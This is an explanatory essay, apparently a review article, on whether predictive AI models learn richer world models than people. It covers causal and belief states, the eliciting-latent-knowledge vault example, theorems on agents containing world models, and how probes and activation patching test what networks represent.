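# Whether predictive AI models learn richer models of the world than people have

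## What does it mean for a model to know more than its observers?

Many AI systems learn by predicting something, such as the next word of a text, the next frames of a video, or the disease a patient has, given a scan. To predict well, a system may build an internal model of whatever produces its observations. For example, it may represent the position of the pieces on a chessboard when given only a list of moves, or the layout of a room when given a camera picture. People who look at the same moves or picture form their own model. If the system's model can contain more than theirs, scientists might learn from it, but its answers would also be harder to check, because the people checking them would know less than the system.

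A *predictor* is a trained system that maps a sequence of observations to a prediction or an answer. Most predictors today are neural networks, programs that pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that control this arithmetic, until the predictions fit the data.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a camera watching a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in the camera's pictures, along with the actions that the vault's machinery might take, and predicts what the camera will show next. In one version, a robber puts up a fake screen, takes the diamond, and is long gone when the screen rips. Suppose we add that the picture flickers for a single frame as the screen goes up. The guards miss the flicker or take it for camera noise. But the predictor's training included thousands of recordings,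 and in some of them a similar flicker came before a torn screen. After the flicker, its forecast shifts toward a tear and an empty pedestal.

While the predictor processes the recording, it computes many intermediate values, called *activations*. Its *latent state* is whatever the activations encode about the situation behind the pictures. If the activations differ according to whether the view is real or fake, the latent state includes the fake, and "knows", which Christiano and colleagues put in quotation marks, need not mean more than that. They argue that to predict the pictures from a camera that no longer shows the real room, a predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. This doesn't quite follow, because a network could link flickers directly to later pictures of torn screens, with no intermediate activations that represent a screen.

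Such a network would lack the right *dynamics*, the rule by which a state changes from one step to the next. A latent state together with dynamics that track how the real situation changes makes a *world model*. In the vault, the screen would stay up in the latent state from frame to frame and the robber would get further away, though the camera shows neither. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) describes a world model with two parts, an encoder that infers the latent state from past observations and actions, and a learned transition function that moves that state forward. The paper also tests whether encoding after the world takes a step gives the same latent state as encoding before the step and then applying the transition function, as it should.

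Definitions of a world model vary. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require only that the network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, not how that state changes. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires enough detail for useful prediction and control. Nobody requires a model of a vault to represent every atom.

### When one model is richer than another

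Suppose a guard and the predictor have watched the same recording. Write h for the history of observations so far, φ(h) for the predictor's latent state after it, and ψ(h) for what the guard then takes the situation to be. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, defines a latent state in just this way, as a function of the history, and the same notation will do for a person. The predictor has the *richer* model when:

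- some function g turns its state into the guard's, so that ψ(h) = g(φ(h)) for every history h;
- no function does the reverse, because there are histories h and h′ with ψ(h) = ψ(h′) but φ(h) ≠ φ(h′);
- for some such pair the future really does differ, P(future | h) ≠ P(future | h′), and the predictor's forecasts differ accordingly.

The first two conditions amount to a standard definition of a strictly finer state abstraction. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines one abstraction as finer than another if any two states that are equivalent under the first are also equivalent under the second.

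The function g can be simple. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that stores what is at every point (x, y, z), and a person who thinks in options such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A program can translate the first description into the second by searching the points for the diamond and checking which option covers its location. It cannot recover the coordinates from "in a robber's pack". An *ontology* is the set of basic variables in which a person or a model describes the world. The two ontologies here differ, but translating from the predictor's to the person's is easy. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when a model's variables do not correspond simply to human ones, and g may then be very hard to find even if it exists.

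The third condition excludes systems that only store information, such as hard disks. A disk containing the whole recording keeps every distinction in the history, so any observer's state is a function of its contents, but the disk has no model of the vault because it makes no forecasts. Kim makes a related point about networks, that preserving more information improves a latent state only if the network's task requires that information.

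Often neither model is richer. Suppose the guard recognises the curator's face and knows that the curator's visits are harmless, while the predictor works from frames too small to tell faces apart. The predictor distinguishes flicker from no flicker, which the guard does not, but it treats the curator like any stranger. Neither one's state can be worked out from the other's, so the two models are incomparable. Economists face the same problem when they rank sources of information. Under the statistician David Blackwell's criterion, given in the textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), one signal is more informative than another if it is more useful for every decision problem. Seeing X and Y together is more informative than seeing X alone, but *Weighted Garbling* (2024) points out that the criterion leaves many pairs of signals unranked.

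The knowledge of people and that of large networks are probably incomparable in most cases. The question of whether a network knows more than people then has no answer until someone specifies a family of histories and a thing to predict.

In a small case the gain from a richer model is easy to work out. Let half of all recordings contain the flicker (it is a badly run vault). After a flicker, the picture tears within the hour nine times in ten; after a steady picture, one time in ten. A guard who lumps the two kinds of recording together finds that a tear follows half the time, and predicts 50/50. The usual score for such forecasts is the log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. The guard's loss is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, every time. A predictor that separates the recordings forecasts 90/10 after a flicker and 10/90 otherwise,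 and its average loss is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The guard's 50/50 forecast is the best possible for anyone who cannot tell the recordings apart. It matches the long-run frequencies exactly, so an audit of the guard's record would find no error. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) states more generally that an observer's uncertainty is the lowest average log loss achievable with the forecasting rules the observer can use, and that a wider set of rules can lower that uncertainty but never raise it.

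Averages can also hide the gap. If the flicker appears in only one recording in a thousand and the other numbers stay the same, the guard gives a tear a probability of about 10%, and its average loss is only 0.0025 bits per forecast higher than the predictor's. On the flicker recordings, the guard's loss is about 3 bits, while the predictor's is still 0.47. A comparison of overall accuracy could easily miss this difference, which is the one that matters to the diamond's owner.

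### Three grades of "more than people have"

The extra content of a richer model can be more or less foreign to people. The fake screen is an *unobserved fact*, one that people can state and understand but cannot infer from their observations. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes several real cases from medicine, including networks that can predict from a photograph of the retina whether the patient smokes. Everyone knows what smoking is, but nobody had known that it could be detected this way.

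An *unfamiliar concept* is a variable or pattern that no person currently uses but some could learn. The best-known candidates come from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted patterns from its network, and four top grandmasters got better at finding moves that fit these patterns after studying examples.

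An *unlearnable concept* is one that no person could learn to use, however it was taught. No example has been confirmed, and it is hard to see what would confirm one, since people who fail to learn a concept may just have been taught badly. Christiano and colleagues describe what one might look like, though only as a possibility. They worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which a network does part of its work through computations that a person would not recognise as abstractions and that may have no short explanation. The idea that some things are permanently beyond human understanding is older than neural networks; the philosopher Colin McGinn has defended it for the mind–body problem.

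The grades can be hard to tell apart in practice. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo astonished commentators with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that behind the move lay a general concept that people have yet to understand. If so, nobody can yet say whether the concept is unfamiliar or unlearnable. The answer may also depend on who is trying to learn it. Schut and colleagues chose champions as pupils because they were the most likely to grasp a program's concepts. The grades call for different remedies. An honest answer in plain words would settle an unobserved fact, and getting one is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. With an unfamiliar concept, people would have to be taught the concept before they could understand such an answer.

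Both papers reuse a diagram that Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of both, drew in 2022. It has two overlapping circles, M for what machines know and H for what humans know. The overlap is what both know, H − M is what only humans know, and M − H is what only machines know. If M contained all of H and more, machines would have the richer model. In Kim's diagram, neither circle contains the other, so neither model is strictly richer than the other.

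A weakness of this picture is that it doesn't specify whether the circles contain concepts or facts about particular situations. If they contain concepts, "fake screen" is in the overlap, and the vault predictor has nothing that the guards lack. If they contain facts, tonight's fake screen belongs in M − H. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that items that seem to be in the overlap would probably turn out to differ between model and human on close inspection. A network's "sentiment" may agree with the human concept on most film reviews but differ from it in some systematic way that nobody has looked for.

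### Other ways for a machine to do better

A machine can beat people at prediction without a richer model, most simply by being faster. Schut and colleagues note that early chess engines ran on human chess knowledge and won because they examined vastly more variations than a player can. Code-breaking is similar. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message carries full information about the enemy's plans, in the sense of classical information theory, but almost no *usable* information for a reader until someone decrypts it. Decryption makes the information usable without adding any new concept of what an enemy might plan.

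ψ(h) should stand for what a person would conclude with ample time and the concepts they already have, so that the comparison doesn't depend on speed. The flicker is still an example of the model knowing more under this definition. Given a week, a guard could find it by going through the recording frame by frame, but would still have no idea that it meant anything. The time must be limited, though, because with unlimited time a person could do the network's arithmetic by hand and match every forecast without understanding any of them.

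The line between computation and concepts is therefore blurred, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think it has to be. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells evolves by a few simple rules, and shapes emerge that move and interact in predictable ways. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by running the rules and ignore the shapes, but one with less does better to learn the kinds of shape and how each behaves. On this view, concepts are partly a way of coping with too little computing power, so a machine with more computing power may need fewer concepts.

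A model can also predict accurately from memory, without understanding. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, though it seems unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. Networks do store large amounts of data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model stores about its particular dataset from what it stores about the process that generated the data, and estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could store about 675 megabytes. A predictor that had memorized last year's vault recordings would predict them perfectly but be no help with a new robbery, so a fair comparison needs recordings from outside the training data.

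*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) defines a statistical shortcut as a spurious rule that holds within the training distribution and fails outside it. Testing a model on new data from the same source will therefore not expose one. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a deliberately absurd case in which researchers trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or from refried beans. The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. They had picked up differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and when the researchers tried to remove one such cue, the networks used another. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites a case in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip-fracture labels with perfect accuracy.

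Shortcuts are a problem for the definition of "richer" because they satisfy it within the training data. The network distinguishes X-rays that a radiologist lumps together, and the distinction improves its forecast. It has even recovered an unobserved fact, which machine took the picture, but that fact has no stable connection with beer. So anyone who calls a model richer has to specify the range of situations in which that holds. In the vault example, if the flicker came from one cheap make of screen, and every fake in the training recordings used that make, a thief with a better screen would fool the predictor as thoroughly as they would fool the guards.

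## Why would training on prediction alone build a model of hidden states?

The vault predictor is trained only to make better forecasts, and its training data contain pictures and actions but no record of whether a screen is up. The main reason to expect it to learn a hidden state anyway comes from the mathematics of forecasting, most of which is older than today's networks.

The best forecast from a history h is P(future | h), the probabilities of the possible futures given that history. Most details of h usually don't affect these probabilities. If someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times, the order of the heads and tails doesn't help predict the next toss, and the two totals are enough. A summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the future is called a *sufficient statistic* for prediction.

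Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, show how to construct the smallest such summary. They put two histories h and h′ in the same group exactly when P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for futures of every length, and they call the groups *causal states*. An observer who remembers only the current causal state can forecast as well as one who remembers the whole history. Any other grouping that forecasts this well must be a subdivision of the causal states (ignoring histories that have zero probability), so no smaller summary can forecast as well. The current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so an observer can update the summary as observations arrive without storing past ones. According to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, states that predict as well as the full history also allow the best strategy under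 any reasonable loss function, so the result doesn't depend on a particular way of scoring forecasts.

The name "causal" is slightly misleading, because Shalizi and Crutchfield mean only that one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that the states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if observers can see the whole system, and a vault camera doesn't show the whole system.

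### Tracking a hidden state

Causal states are groups of histories, and their connection to hidden states is easiest to see in a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible signal at each step. For example, a machine might have two hidden states, A and B. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B; otherwise it emits "0". After each signal, it switches states with probability 0.1. An observer knows these probabilities but sees only the signals, and starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely.

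Suppose the first signal is a "1". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine was in A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.727.

The machine may then have switched, so the probability that it is in A now is

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 ≈ 0.682,

and the probability that the next signal is also a "1" is

0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 ≈ 0.641.

The observer's probabilities for the hidden states, here 0.682 for A and 0.318 for B, make up the *belief state*. It is a sufficient statistic, because two histories that lead to the same belief imply the same future. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating it:

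η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**).

Here η is the row of current probabilities and x is the signal that arrives. T(x) is a table whose entry in row i, column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, reached much the same idea by another route. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces the idea to 1965 and notes that one later version defines a state only by what it predicts.

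A cruder summary would make the observer's forecasts less accurate. Counting heads was enough for the bent coin, but here the order matters. The probability that the next signal is a "1" is 0.502 after "1" and then "0", but 0.553 after "0" and then "1", because the more recent signal is better evidence about the current state. A network trained on long runs of these signals can reach the lowest possible loss only if its forecasts change with the belief in the same way. If b is the probability of A, the right forecast for another "1" is 0.3 + 0.5b, so anyone with the network's exact forecasts could solve for b. A network that forecasts perfectly therefore has to compute the belief, even though A and B never appear in the training data.

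In this machine, the belief about the hidden state and the next-symbol forecast carry the same information, but in other processes they often don't. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. After "01", an observer knows that the random bit is next and forecasts 50/50. After "10", the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle, and again forecasts 50/50. But the symbol after next is certain to be a 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being a 0 in the second. An observer who merged the two histories because their next-symbol forecasts agree would make a worse forecast one step later. Training scores only next-symbol forecasts, but it scores them at every position, so information about the distant future eventually helps predict the next symbol.

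This argument is close to a proof for a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward only its current activations, so it can't recover information it has dropped. But most current language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier item at each step. A transformer could in principle ignore the difference between "01" and "10" when it doesn't matter and work it out from scratch when it does. Shai and colleagues called the implication "much less obvious" for transformers and tested it.

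### Belief states inside transformers

They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with three to five states. They calculated the ideal observer's belief for every input, then fitted a linear map to that belief from the activations in the *residual stream*, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In their first process, called Mess3, a belief over three states is a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Repeated updating produces a fractal pattern of these points. The fitted map recovered the fractal from the transformer's 64 activations, including on the 80% of the data kept out of the fit. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not just an artefact of the fitting.

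Mess3 has the same weakness as the A/B machine, because the belief can be worked out from the next-symbol forecast. The second process avoids this by emitting two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. This gives 36 possible beliefs, many with identical next-symbol forecasts. If the transformer encoded only those forecasts, it should have represented those beliefs the same way. Instead, distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) far better than distances between next-symbol forecasts (0.31). The beliefs appeared only in the combined activations of all the layers, which makes sense because the last layer only has to output the next symbol.

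These results showed that the beliefs could be read from the activations, but not that the network used them. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both in six open-source language models. Each was given sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The language models received no extra training, so they had to work out both the process and its current state from the prompt. At the best layer, linear maps recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief with the encoding of a different belief, the forecast shifted to what the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't produce that forecast, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the network.

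The models' own forecasts were less impressive, typically about as good as those of a rule that looks at only the last four or so symbols. Yet in most cases a simple readout fitted to the activations made better forecasts than the model did, which suggests that the models held relevant information that they didn't fully use. Balcells and colleagues had selected processes that the models predicted well, and they caution that linear fits can find apparent structure where there is none. They also leave open whether the information beyond the next-symbol forecast affects later predictions.

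Such structure is harder to find when nobody knows the hidden process in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search that uses sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that represent a model's activations using a few features from a large learned set. A group of features can form the right shape without representing beliefs, because each feature may just cover a different region of some shared variable. Only one group passed both a test of its predictions and an intervention test. The evidence that transformers can track beliefs is good, but it comes almost entirely from processes that researchers built.

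### Equal forecasts from different internal codes

The theory determines which histories an optimal predictor must distinguish, but not how the network encodes the difference. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) illustrates this with a walker on a square grid that takes 20 random steps and has to finish at a set point. The network receives the moves (left, right, up or down) but never the position, and predicts the next move. Forecasting the rest of the walk requires only the position (x, y) and the number of steps taken, t.

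In one version, obstacles leave only up and down available at three different positions. The forecast for the next move is the same at all three, but the moves possible later differ. The transformers' activations still distinguished these positions. After the first attention step, in which a transformer combines information from earlier items, three numbers (x/t, y/t and log t) accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in the activations. The network computed the average displacement simply by giving opposite codes to opposite moves and taking a nearly even average over all the moves so far.

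The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks, and these reached the same loss as the transformers, the lowest possible. Linear maps could also read the position from their activations. But the three numbers accounted for only part of the activations and were mixed with other information, and no stage of the computation isolated them as the transformers' first step did. The researchers call this difference between equally accurate networks a "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of one event. The walks are also an easy case, since an observer who sees every move always knows the position.

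The problem of *identifiability* is whether data determine the variables behind them. For the A/B machine, a network could store the probability b, the odds b/(1 − b), or the forecast 0.3 + 0.5b equally well. It needn't have anything that corresponds to A and B. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate any given process, and they expect networks to learn the belief states of a minimal one. The linear layout they found isn't necessary for good prediction, because a transformer with hand-set weights solved the three-bit process perfectly without it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, whose trained world models often got the dynamics of simple simulated systems wrong, conclude that current training objectives fail to recover the process that generated the data.

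In the vault case, an optimal predictor must therefore make different predictions for histories with and without a fake screen if their futures differ. It doesn't need a "screen" variable that someone could look up.

### A theorem about agents

So far the argument has concerned systems that forecast. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for systems that act. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the transition probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the state fully and acts without randomness. It must also be good at a wide range of goals. For any goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given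 state leads to some particular next state. The theorem is that anyone can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, a questioner offers the agent a series of bets to find a probability P, such as the chance that pulling a lever opens a door. In each bet, the agent pulls the lever n times and can satisfy either of two goals, having the door open at most k times or having it open more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of them. By varying k, the questioner finds the point where the agent's choice changes, which is near nP, and divides by n to estimate P. An agent with no information about P would need repeated luck to choose well.

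In the paper's experiment, on a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This happened even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The theorem's most important limit for this question is that it assumes the agent sees the full state, so nothing is hidden from it. The theorem also guarantees little about rare transitions. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 for P = 0.5, but for P = 0.01 it is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have no record of that transition at all. For agents that care only about the next state, Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to recover anything about the transition probabilities. Nor does the theorem show that an agent uses its model to plan, or that it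 represents which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that last restriction and also allows agents to act at random, but its error bound is looser and it requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes points out that the extended result, oddly, holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

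In both versions, the questioner must also list the states in order to set the goals. The resulting model is therefore in the questioner's vocabulary, and may contain unobserved facts but not unfamiliar concepts. The theorem is good evidence that competence over long horizons requires information about how the world changes, but weak evidence that this information goes beyond human concepts.

### How far does the argument reach?

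The argument from prediction applies only to distinctions that affect the observations. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera that is so good that the pictures, now and later, are the same as they would be without it. The best possible predictor of those pictures would assign the same small probability to the screen being there in both cases, so it wouldn't help the diamond's owner. Kim adds that a state sufficient for predicting observations may still lack distinctions that matter for choosing actions, and that passive watching doesn't determine what would happen under a different action. For example, if a red light comes on before the vault doors lock in every recording, a predictor can use the light to forecast the lock, but the recordings don't show whether unscrewing the bulb would keep the doors open.

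Capacity is a further limit. Mess3 has only three hidden states, but its fractal contains infinitely many distinct beliefs. For natural language or board games, according to Shai and colleagues, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer could hold it only in compressed form. Which parts it would keep is an open question. Training favours distinctions according to how much they reduce the average loss. Representing a rare flicker reduces the loss so little that a network short of capacity might do better to use it to represent the lighting.

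Even a network with enough capacity learns from a finite sample, which won't include a new kind of robbery. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the analysis of an ideal learner does not predict whether or how a network will generalise to sequences absent from its training.

Within these limits, the argument also covers patterns that people have no concept for. The definition of a causal state refers to histories and futures, not to an observer's vocabulary, so an optimal predictor must respond to any pattern in the pictures that changes the odds of what comes next.

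Jerpelea (2026) tested something close to this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every word or part of a word. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same but sometimes moved to a neighbour. Jerpelea chose directions that were unrelated to one another and as hard as possible to spot by eye, so the variable they formed was not an existing concept. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear map from the transformer's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. An ideal observer with full access to the nudged language model and the rule governing the nudges would have identified it 76.2% of the time.

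Most of this success came from recognising the current direction, and little from learning the rule for switching. A second network, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, tracked the ideal beliefs nearly as well on the same documents (R² of 0.41, against 0.49 for the first network). Still, the first network's activations did reflect the ring, since their averages for the eight directions fitted a ring in the true order better than in any of the 2,519 other possible orders. No one checked whether human readers could learn to notice the variable, so its grade is unknown. The experiment shows that a network can pick up a regularity that nobody named for it, but can still fall well short of the ideal beliefs.

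Let ψ(h) again stand for what a person takes the situation to be after history h, and suppose that even the best forecasts based on ψ(h) are worse than the best forecasts based on h itself. Then ψ(h) must be the same for some histories that call for different forecasts, because otherwise forecasts based on it could be as good as those based on h. An optimal predictor separates those histories, so it meets two of the three conditions for a richer model. It makes distinctions that the person doesn't, and those distinctions matter for prediction. It may not meet the third, because the person can also hold details that don't help predict anything, such as the colour of a visitor's tie.

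This reasoning applies to an optimal predictor, and no one has shown that any large network is optimal. A real network can have a lower average loss than people and still miss things that people notice, as when the guard recognises the curator. Its lower loss may also come from distinctions that nobody cares about. A network that forecasts camera noise very well would predict the next picture better than every guard, but might never have detected the screen.

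## How can one find out what a network represents?

A network's activations are a long list of numbers, with no labels to show which of them, if any, relate to a fake screen. Researchers usually search for this kind of information by training a *probe*, a small model that estimates a chosen quantity from the activations. The linear maps that recovered belief states from transformers were probes.

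### Training a probe

Suppose the vault's owner wants to know whether the predictor keeps track of the diamond after the screen goes up. The guards stage a few hundred robberies with a radio tag on the diamond, so they know how far it has travelled even though the camera doesn't show it. They run the recordings through the predictor and save the activations a₁, …, aₙ from one layer, together with the true distance y. A linear probe estimates the distance as a weighted sum:

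ŷ = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b.

Fitting the probe means finding the weights and the constant b that minimise the squared errors on the training recordings, without changing the predictor. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), which looked for coordinates and dates in the Llama-2 language models, also penalised large weights to make the probes less likely to fit noise.

The guards then score the probe on recordings that they kept out of the fit. The usual score for a number is

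R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than that gets a negative score. Say there are only two activations, and the fitted probe is ŷ = 2a₁ − a₂ + 1. On four new robberies it gives:

| a₁ | a₂ | Estimate (m) | True distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
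| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the average of 5 metres add up to 20, so R² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. For categories such as "screen" and "no screen", the usual score is the percentage of correct answers.

A linear probe can miss information that a network contains. If the screen is up exactly when a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs, no weighted sum of the two can separate up from down, but a small neural network could. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes in several languages. A low score may also mean that the researchers looked in the wrong place, as *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) warns about its own probes for the spelling of words.

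Researchers may also fail to find a representation because they looked for the wrong quantity. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) gives the example of a text about objects in boxes. A model that only has to count the objects in each box doesn't need to remember which box holds the key, so a probe for the key's location could fail even if the model counts perfectly. In the paper's planning task, language models that performed well tended to keep the information needed to reach the goal and drop the rest of the scene.

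### What a good score can hide

High scores are harder to interpret than low ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input. In the vault, a large probe trained on staged robberies might learn what the flicker means even if the predictor's activations merely store the picture. Its score would then mostly measure what the probe learned rather than what the predictor represents.

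Hewitt and Liang proposed the *control task* as a remedy. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo couldn't have learned these labels, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, the second could have relied much more on memorization.

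The control also changed a conclusion about which layer of ELMo better represents parts of speech. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but probes on the second were clearly more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may simply be because it makes individual words easier to identify.

Control tasks aren't a clean test of the probe either. A probe can memorize a word's random label only if it can recognize the word from the activations, so the control score depends partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem with a new kind of probe, which scored 74% on random labels. Hewitt and Liang's measure ranked it the least selective probe in the comparison, though another test had ranked it the most selective. Researchers still use controls of this kind, and adapt them to the shortcut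 they want to rule out. For probes that predict coordinates, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the coordinates among the places and measured how much of the resulting error the real probe removed.

Even a simple, selective probe may find only what was already easy to extract from the data. *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the best-known case, used linear probes to recover the coordinates of places around the world from the activations of the largest Llama-2 model, with an R² of 0.91. It took this as evidence for the basic ingredients of a world model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried the same kind of probe on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of 300 numbers, one per word, that summarize which words tend to occur near which others in a large body of text. These vectors have no layers and do not process context.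 In the first version of the study, with 100 cities, the best R² was 0.71 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude.

With 100 cities, only about 20 were left for testing. A later version of the study uses the places from the Llama-2 work and holds out about 6,700 of them. The word vectors do worse there, scoring 0.47 to 0.57, compared with 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Some of that gap comes from ambiguous names. Static vectors for entities, which would give Paris in Texas a different vector from Paris in France, reached 0.79, while Llama-2 reached about 0.9 on the same places.

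The probes often pick up on mundane things. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Knowing a place's country is nearly enough to predict its coordinates, since guessing the country's average gives an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, the latitudes probed from Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, and those from one set of word vectors had 0.06. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, the probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average.

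So a network can have a high R² for coordinates even if it has sorted places by country but never arranged the countries on a map. This makes claims that rest on decoding accuracy alone much weaker. Llama-2 still does better than the entity vectors, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km, and Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The result also gives some support to the argument from prediction, because word vectors come from text alone and still contain a rough map. Barenholtz recommends reporting every such result next to static vectors for the same items, which takes little extra work.

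### Testing whether the network uses the information

A network can also carry information that it never uses. To test whether it uses a piece of information, researchers make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations, and see whether the output changes as expected. In one method, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues, researchers find the direction that a probe reads, remove it from the activations, and measure how much worse the network performs. If performance stays the same, the network probably didn't need that direction, though it may hold the same information elsewhere.

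A more specific test is *activation patching*, in which researchers copy part of the network's state from one input to another. Let h_b be the state on a base input, say a steady recording, and h_s the state on a source input, the same recording with a flicker. To copy only what lies along one direction d (of length 1), they replace h_b with

h_b + [d · (h_s − h_b)] d

and let the network carry on from there. If d is the direction that the screen probe reads, and the predictor now forecasts a torn screen, then its forecast depends on something along d. The swapping of belief states in language models was an intervention of this general kind.

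Researchers often let a training procedure choose d, which can exaggerate the effect they measure. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a small language model whose answer about a film review depends on whether the review is favourable. Copying the whole last state before the output has exactly the same effect as switching the review, but copying one learned direction of that state has three times the effect. This can happen because the effects of perpendicular parts of a state roughly add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction contributes +3, the rest contributes about −2, and the total is 1. The training rewarded larger effects, so it found a direction whose effect the rest of the state normally partly cancels. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to aim for the natural effect, most of the excess disappeared. Learned directions can even have an effect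 at places in the network where copying the whole state has no significant effect, so a strong effect alone doesn't show that researchers have found where the network represents a concept.

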